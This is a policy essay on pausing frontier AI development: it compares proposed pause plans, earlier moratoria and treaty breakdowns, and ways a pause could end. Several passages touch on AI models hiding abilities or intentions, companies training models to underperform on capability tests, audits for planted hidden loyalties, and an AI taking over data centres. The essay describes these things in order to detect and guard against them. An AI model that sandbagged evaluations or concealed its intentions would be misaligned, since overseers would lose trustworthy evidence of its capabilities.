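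Plan S has no timetable, because its supporters would wait until somebody can build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. Their draft also treats concentrated power as less urgent than alignment. World leaders "may also wish" to require progress on concentrated power before lifting the restrictions, so a long pause could end without any such progress.

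Carlsmith prefers something between the two plans. He thinks a pause of a few years is more feasible than one of decades, and more valuable, because researchers would do the easiest and most useful work first. He wants them to study real AI systems during the pause, and he wants developers to have a way to get approval for each further step.

A waiting period of 14 to 90 days gives evaluators time to test one model. They might find that it cheats or hides its abilities, but no legislature will pass a law in that time and no follower will catch up by much. Under the longer version proposed by Lifland and colleagues, companies would have to wait nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. The public would probably get each model before companies used it to help build the next one, which would reduce one of the insiders' advantages. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies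 are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated those last.

Lifland and colleagues consider time gained late in development the most valuable, because the danger is greater by then and the AIs are better at safety research. For passing laws, time gained early may be more valuable, because legislators are in a stronger position while companies and armies still depend on people who can refuse to cooperate and no developer is far ahead. A government that waits until late in development to impose a delay may get more safety research but no longer be able to restrain whoever controls the AI.

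### What would people do with several decades?

A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that Kokotajlo's group had preferred Plan A to Plan S partly because it didn't see what people would do differently with the extra time. The critic proposed using that time to develop genetic or other technology that makes people more intelligent. The critic argued that humanity in its present state shouldn't make an irreversible decision about superintelligence, just as nobody should make an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

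The scenario's author replied that enhancement was only one way the world might be better prepared after a few decades. By then, companies might have to prove that their AI is safe, instead of critics having to prove that it is dangerous. People might reason better about public questions, or have lie detectors whose designs anyone could inspect. The world might also be worse prepared, for example if the cleverer people raced to superintelligence faster.

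The critic thought these alternatives much weaker and imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. The average person would then reach a level that about one person in 740 reaches today. The author answered that such an increase was almost impossible within 30 years and would take at least 40 even if everything went extremely quickly, since most people would accept the technology only after seeing the first enhanced children grow up. He thought it very unlikely even after 60 years of a strict global ban on AI development. He also pointed out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent and are racing anyway.

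A participant who works on enhancement thought that selecting or editing genes before birth was quite likely to work within a couple of decades, and that enhancing adults would be much harder. But even if the method worked in 20 years, the first children would need about another 25 years to become researchers, so a pause would have to last around 45 years to benefit from them. Biologists could do the work without more capable AI, though several participants expected powerful AI to speed it up.

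Enhancement has no clear effect on monopolised control. A cleverer public might be harder to deceive, but if only the rich could afford the technology, or one government kept it for its own officials, a small group would have another advantage over everyone else.

Another participant proposed dismantling the factories and machines that make AI chips, so that even if the agreement failed, the race would take 10 to 20 years to restart. He didn't think the extra time needed a special project, and expected the world to improve by itself. If the great powers of 2126 were as friendly as France and Germany are now, he would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development. The author thought such a plan might be as good as Plan A or better, but could imagine talks about a restart dragging on without agreement while a covert project came within a few years of automating AI research.

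A long-term trend towards peace is a good reason for delay only if the pause lasts long enough to benefit from it. France and Germany became friends in the century after 1926, but a 15-year pause starting that year would have ended in the middle of the Second World War. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S if he became convinced that countries could make stable deals lasting decades. He and his critics therefore disagree about how long an agreement can last, as well as about what to do with the time.

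### How scientists and governments used two earlier moratoria

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. They also proposed how to use the time. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee and writing guidelines, and they called for an international meeting.

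In February 1975, the scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Biologists had also developed weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. In about two years, a short moratorium had led to safer methods, written rules and a committee to oversee them. The scientists had a narrow problem and an early date for their meeting, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

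The scientists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s used the time to work on laboratory safety, not to decide who would control the technology. The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was beginning a secret programme to use genetic engineering in such weapons. The NIH's guidelines bound the researchers it funded, but private companies followed them voluntarily.

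A moratorium between rival states went less well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 and negotiated in Geneva over a permanent ban. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. The three countries still disagreed about inspections on each other's territory almost three years into the moratorium, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The next month it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested.

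The delay wasn't entirely wasted, because negotiators learned more about which tests they could detect from a distance. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The diplomats in Geneva had far more time than the scientists at Asilomar, but they didn't have a government on each side willing to let the other's inspectors in.

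A pause between the United States and China would resemble the nuclear test moratorium more than the scientists' moratorium, and limiting presidents and companies is a much bigger job than writing laboratory rules. Both cases suggest that, before the pause starts, the organisers should settle who will do the work and by what date. The nuclear case also suggests agreeing on inspections first, because three years of talks may not produce an agreement.

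### Signs that monopolised control has become less likely

Outsiders could measure several things at the start of a pause and again three years later. The table gives an imaginary example.

| What outsiders measure | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Developers within three months of the leader, counting unreleased models | 2, both American | 6, in three countries |
| How long staff use a new model before the public can | 4 months | 2 weeks |
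| The leading country's share of the world's AI computing power | 70% | 65% |
| Planted loyalties that outside auditors find in test models | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Companies that supply the army's most capable AI | 1 | 3 |
| Who must approve changes to the army's AI | The president's appointees | Those appointees and a legislative committee |
| Court orders about AI that the government has lost and obeyed | 0 | 2 |
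| Military AI laboratories closed to inspectors | Unknown | At least 1 |

In this example, control by a single company has become less likely. The leader has five close competitors instead of one, and its staff have only a two-week advantage over the public. These gains could disappear if faster progress after the pause turned small leads into large ones again, so outsiders should keep measuring the lead.

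The risk of a state monopolising control would have hardly changed. Other countries would have equally good models, but the leading country could still run far more copies of its own. Another way to measure the risk would be to assess whether each rival could keep its AI running if the leading country cut off that rival's supply of chips.

For the audit, a referee secretly trains hidden loyalties into 20 models and mixes them with ordinary ones, and the auditors try to identify them. Finding all 20 is encouraging but doesn't prove that auditors will catch every case, because auditors with a 14% chance of missing each loyalty would still find all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The test also covers only the kinds of loyalty the referee thought of.

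Lifland and colleagues warn that companies could try to cheat on these measurements by training their models to underperform in capability tests. They suggest that evaluators give a model extra training on the test tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities, and that automated auditors check the company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

The evidence on insider control is mixed. The army has three AI suppliers, the legislature has a say in changes to the army's AI, and the government has twice obeyed a court that ruled against it. That compliance is better evidence of a working check than a new, untested law. But at least one military laboratory is closed to inspectors. If the people who run it answer only to the president, and its models have kept improving while everyone else's stood still, insider control may be more likely than before the pause, even if the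 other indicators look good.

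## How a pause ends and what follows

A military laboratory that kept improving its models during a pause would have its greatest advantage on the day the pause ended, because everyone else would be starting from older models. How the pause ends partly determines whether anyone could turn such an advantage into monopolised control. It may end on a set date, when developers pass a safety test, when governments repeal the rules or when the agreement breaks down, or it may never end.

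### Endings that people can see coming

A set end date would probably leave a smaller gap between the leading company and its competitors than a surprise ending would, because everyone could prepare. Companies would order chips, plan training runs and hire researchers in advance, and all of them could start on the same day. The advantage would go to whoever had the most computing power by then. A company that had sold the best model throughout the pause would have years of revenue to spend on chips, but its competitors would have had the same notice.

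Doubt about when the pause will end would undo some of this. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, argues that governments tend to extend temporary bans, because the coalition that won the ban still exists and now has the status quo on its side. A company that expected an extension might not spend billions preparing to restart. A competitor with better contacts in government could learn that the pause would not be extended and get a head start.

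If the pause ends with a safety test that each developer takes separately, the first to pass could gain a legal monopoly. Suppose company A passes in March and nobody else passes until the following February. For eleven months, only A would have permission to build more advanced AI. Governments could instead test the training method. If A developed a method that scientists agreed was safe, A would have to publish it and everyone could use it. This would remove most of A's head start, but it would also give A less reason to pay for the research. The draft treaty behind Plan S, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which sounds more like a test of the method than of a company.

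Governments may also change their minds. *Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) lists several ways a limit on training compute could disappear suddenly. Attitudes to AI might change, a foreign rival might cause a "Sputnik moment", or a court might find the limit illegal. Any five-year pause would also have to survive at least one American presidential election. If a court struck down the American limit while China's ban was still in force, American companies with spare chips and a training plan ready would be the first to resume training. China would probably respond by lifting its own ban, which would end the agreement.

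### How two nuclear agreements broke down

A country that plans to break an agreement can choose the date and prepare in secret, so breakdown is the ending most likely to give one state a decisive lead. But agreements can also decay slowly, and the country that leaves may not be the one that takes the lead.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors stopped visiting missile bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never went back. Russia suspended the treaty almost three years later, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to tensions over Ukraine, and the limits expired almost six years after the inspections stopped. Neither country gained a decisive lead in that time, partly because missiles and submarines take years to build and many of them are visible to satellites. AI developers could train several generations of models in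 six years, and satellites could not show how capable those models were. If inspectors had to leave the data centres, each government would be under pressure to restart AI development long before the agreement expired.

The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016. The United States left in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them. It still had its scientists and many stored centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and it had better centrifuge designs because the deal had allowed some research to continue. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with a maximum of about 20% before the deal.

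An AI agreement would leave its members in a similar position. They would keep their researchers and most of their chips, and under Plan A they would also know every method that regulators had banned. Plan A relies on the threat to destroy computing power built since the deal. Davidson points out in Forethought's critique that this threat works only while both governments still believe a fast intelligence explosion is too dangerous. A later president who no longer believed that would have little reason to carry out the threat.

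### A pause that never ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) estimated a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed end. He sorted earlier moratoriums into those that governments soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 halt on gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) both ended, though the second lasted three years. Bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes have remained in place.

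Barnett also cites Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium and shut its seven oldest nuclear reactors. None of them restarted. Parliament voted that summer to close the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. The moratorium gave an opportunity to an anti-nuclear movement that was already old and well organised. Germany had first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had extended the plants' lives only months before the accident, so the case is a little less striking than it sounds.

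The movement against advanced AI is much younger, but Barnett has other reasons to expect a pause to be extended. If governments demand proof that a new system is safe, he doubts anyone could supply it even in decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close inspection. He also thinks that the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump in capability people will expect when it ends, which will make them more reluctant to end it.

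AI companies might be divided over ending the pause, though an industry normally lobbies against a ban on its work. The company with the best model could keep selling it without fear of a competitor releasing a better one, and might quietly prefer an extension. Companies that were behind would want to resume development, but they would have less money to spend on lobbying.

An endless pause would also need enforcement, which would have to get stricter as computing gets cheaper. Barnett estimates that developers might eventually be able to train human-level AI with 10^24 operations, which cost about $1 million in 2023. If a ban raised chip prices roughly tenfold, he thinks technical progress could cancel the increase within a decade. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that keeping up a ban for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review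 of the plan, also predicts that slowing AI research tenfold would require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance.

The enforcers would then have AI that nobody else could lawfully match, which would come close to monopolised control even if development never restarted. Barnett adds that the distrust and corruption that grew under such a regime might outlast it. He compares this to eastern Germany, where communist rule still affects how people vote.

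A pause could also last longer than anyone intended, which was Kokotajlo's worry about the proposal to dismantle the chip industry. In his example, it is 2040 and people have learned to live without computers, but governments still can't agree on how to restart AI safely and openly while spreading power widely. Meanwhile, a covert project with perhaps 100,000 chips has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030. Only this project is in a position to restart. It is a few years from automating AI research, and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that.

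The participant who had proposed dismantling the industry replied that spies would probably discover such a project and that its chips would wear out. He also argued that any AI it produced would have little to take over. In a world without large data centres or robots, even a very clever AI would have to build its factories and drones from nothing, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, it could take over some of the existing data centres and robots.

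That is a good argument for dismantling as protection against a covert project, but it does not resolve the stalled talks. The terms of a restart determine who will lead afterwards, so they may be harder to agree on than the terms of a halt. Governments would have a better chance of settling them before the pause begins, when nobody knows who will be ahead at the end.

### How much progress would be waiting?

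Overhang is unused potential for progress that builds up during a pause, as chips or methods improve, and that developers can use quickly afterwards. Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so a five-year pause leaves AI five years behind where it would have been. In the other, AI immediately catches up to where it would have been. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

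A full jump is unlikely, partly because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 operations would go better if they had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI also speeds up research, earns money and attracts investors and staff, and a pause interrupts much of this.

In the model where progress resumes at its old rate, a leader that pauses alone permanently loses a month of its lead for every month it waits, but in the model where it can jump ahead after the pause, it gets its lead back.

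Suppose that governments stop frontier training for five years while chips keep improving. In the 2023 debate, Belrose used an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. That gives two doublings in five years, so the same budget would buy four times as much. Without the pause, training runs would have grown far more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that comes to between

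4^5 ≈ 1,000 and 5^5 ≈ 3,000 times as much.

The fourfold gain from cheaper chips is therefore worth about one year of the lost growth.

More recent figures change this a little. If computing power gets 30% cheaper each year, it will be about six times cheaper after five years (1/0.7^5 ≈ 6). Training runs probably could not have kept growing this fast for five years anyway, because most of the growth comes from bigger budgets. Even with chips six times cheaper, a run a thousand times larger than one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $170 billion. A pause would therefore probably prevent less growth than the 1,000- to 3,000-fold figure suggests.

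Better methods add to the overhang. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate behind the draft treaty's limits, and that the compute used in training runs would have grown fourfold a year without a pause. Effective compute, which combines both effects, would then have grown twelvefold a year. The table uses this rate to convert each gain into years of progress that developers could make up after restarting.

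| What continues during a five-year pause | Gain in effective compute | Progress available at the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| Chips get 30% cheaper each year | 6-fold | 0.7 years |
| Chips get cheaper and research on methods continues | 1,400-fold | 2.9 years |
| Research continues and developers double their computing power each year | 7,800-fold | 3.6 years |
| Everything, as if there had been no pause | 250,000-fold | 5 years |

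The doubling in the fourth row is close to the growth in the world's stock of AI chips that the Plan A scenario implies up to 2029. The sizes are rough because the rates come from a period when people did nearly all the research, but a pause that stops research leaves much less overhang than one that stops only large training runs, which leaves more than half of the missed progress ready to use.

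A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated a much larger jump, 32,000-fold after only three years, by multiplying 64 for better chips, 64 for better methods and 8 for bigger budgets. The factor for chips assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times better than the last. But Nvidia took more than two years to follow the 4090 with the 5090. If chips became 30% cheaper each year, they would be about three times cheaper after three years, so the factor of 64 is far too high.

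### Would a jump favour whoever restarts first?

Belrose argued in 2023 that governments would find it hard to pause chip development, because the same chips have many other uses. When a pause on AI ended, developers could then use years of hardware improvements at once. AI could improve so suddenly that one or a handful of systems gained immense power. She meant power held by the AIs themselves, but a company or state that controlled the first of them would benefit in the same way. She also doubted that governments under pressure to end the pause would restart development gradually.

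A jump doesn't create a gap if two equal developers restart on the same day with the same chips. But one will usually be ready first, and fast progress magnifies any lead. If developers used up the progress left by the 2.9-year case (35 months) in six months, they would be moving at almost six times the ordinary speed. If A were ready one month before B, A would then be almost six months of ordinary progress ahead, instead of one.

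Such a large gap would be temporary. Once A had used up the overhang, it would slow to the ordinary speed, and B would catch up until it was one month behind again. To gain monopolised control, A would have to do something in those few months that B couldn't undo, such as sabotaging B's data centres or automating its own research so thoroughly that it never slowed down.

The result depends on how fast developers can use the overhang. If it took them two years instead of six months, A's lead would peak at about a month and a half of progress. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that they would need a long time, because they would also have to rebuild teams and tools, and many steps must happen in order. A commenter on Forethought's critique of Plan A similarly objects to Davidson's estimate that a year's intelligence explosion might shrink to a day, since more chips would not make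 a week-long experiment finish sooner.

A pause would also reduce the overhang by cutting investment. AI companies would order fewer chips, chipmakers would spend less on new factories and designs, and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* doubted the effect would be large, because people would still want chips to run existing models and chipmakers would finish projects already under way.

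Each side may be right about a different length of pause. In Larsen and Dean's example, about two-thirds of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. If a pause freed all of that to serve customers, the company would need no new chips until its customers' use had tripled. With use doubling every year, that would take about 19 months. A two-year pause could therefore seriously damage chip investment, while in a five-year pause demand might recover well before the end. Plan A would avoid the fall in demand because it deliberately expands computing power.

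*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether a faster restart is more dangerous, since researchers would know more about alignment by then and neither people nor AIs would have to go as fast as possible. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of losing control of AI but a weaker one to the fear of monopolised control, because better alignment would also make the first powerful AI more obedient to its owner.

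How much overhang matters also depends on what would happen without a pause. Davidson considers it a minor drawback for someone who is 99% sure that the present course ends in extinction, but it could be a major one for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion.

A pause on only the largest training runs would help competition because, as another commenter on the overhang post noted, newer companies could use the time to learn what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already know. Capabilities would still make a large jump when the pause ended, but more companies would be ready to compete.

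### What happened with other technologies

Heninger looked for cases where something external stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up. He examined several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, and found one partial example.

The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses. Engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet engine for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, almost to the old trend, before stalling again.

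Two other graphs had the right shape, but nothing external had stopped progress in either technology. Optical cables stalled because the next generation needed three simultaneous design changes, and particle accelerators improved quickly whenever physicists found a better design. The United States did fully reverse its ban on alcohol in 1933, but Heninger found no usable price data, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

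A reader later suggested warships as a possible example of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and after the treaty system lapsed in 1936 the United States built an enormous fleet. Heninger found a pattern like overhang in the American and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. A specialist then convinced him that the data were too poor to trust. War is also a simpler explanation for the shipbuilding. That is only partly reassuring about AI, because a pause that ended in a crisis between the United States and China might also lead to wartime budgets.

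Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. He gives the example of nuclear power, where campaigners for lighter regulation hope to make new reactors about ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s. They don't expect costs to drop to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now, about a million times cheaper.

Heninger's search is fair evidence about ordinary bans, but AI differs in important ways. Governments rarely reverse a ban completely, and after the 1974 moratorium they kept stricter rules on recombinant DNA than before, whereas a breakdown of an AI pause would remove every limit at once. Bans also drive away investors, but AI companies would still be earning money from existing models. Few people cared about land speed records, and Heninger himself notes that somebody might have built a jet car earlier if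 the technology had been more important.

Iran's enrichment programme may be a closer comparison, because the government badly wanted the technology and had kept the means to resume. Iran passed its old level within two years of abandoning the limits. One case can't establish a rule, and nobody knows how far Iran would have got without the deal. But it is a reason to rely on Heninger's conclusion after an orderly ending and not after a breakdown.

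### Four ways to restart

Suppose again that A and B are level when the pause ends, that A is ready a month before B, and that 35 months of progress are available, which developers could use up in six months. For the licences, suppose that each allows a model one year of progress ahead of the last, and that B gets its licence six months after A.

| Restart design | Largest gap between first and second | How long it lasts |
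|---|---|---|
| Full lifting at once | Almost 6 months of progress | About 5 months, then it shrinks to 1 month |
| Ceiling that rises at the ordinary speed | 1 month of progress | About a week after B starts |
| Licence for each training run | 1 year of progress | About 6 months, if both runs take equally long |
| Joint international project | No gap between members, but nobody else is close | As long as the project lasts |

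Lifting the pause completely favours the developers who are most prepared. Governments could reduce their advantage by announcing the date early and requiring developers to share their methods beforehand, but they couldn't make everyone's data centres equally large.

A rising ceiling, as in Plan A, leaves the smallest gap because company A can't use the overhang to run ahead, while B can use it to catch up. But cheaper chips and better methods would keep adding to the overhang, so a ceiling that rose at the ordinary speed would take about seven years to use up the 35 months, and one that rose twice as fast would take about two. Until the overhang was gone, a country that broke the agreement could still jump ahead.

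The parties would also need a rule for raising the ceiling. 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040* that Plan A has no procedure for such decisions. If raising the ceiling requires both countries to agree, either can halt a slow restart indefinitely. If the ceiling rises unless both object, either can force it up by not objecting, even when the other has good evidence of danger.

With licences, officials decide who goes first. The United States took a similar approach in 2017, when it ended its pause on funding gain-of-function research and began reviewing risky projects individually before funding them. Stein-Perlman prefers safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a gradually rising compute limit, to a fixed limit that simply ends. Audits could catch a dangerous model that a compute limit would miss. But a slow or biased licensing office could give a favoured company a year's lead without breaking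 any rule. Officials could reduce that lead by licensing smaller steps and announcing all decisions on the same day. If each step were worth two months of progress, a company that had to wait for its licence would be two months behind instead of twelve.

In a joint international project, several governments would build the most capable AI together and forbid anyone else to compete. This would end the race between the members, but the project's staff and directors would have AI that no one outside could match. Each member could keep a copy of the trained model as protection against the others, but a member that left would then take the most capable AI with it.

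The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control nuclear material and dangerous nuclear plants. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have given up the chance to build any. The Soviet Union refused. *Plan A by AI 2040* says the Baruch Plan "wasn't hopelessly far from working", but a joint AI project would face the same dispute over what the leader may keep while the others wait.

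A ceiling, licences and a joint project all require inspectors to stay in the data centres after the pause ends. If they left then, nobody could check that developers were obeying the new limits, and each would have to assume that its rivals had restarted at full speed.
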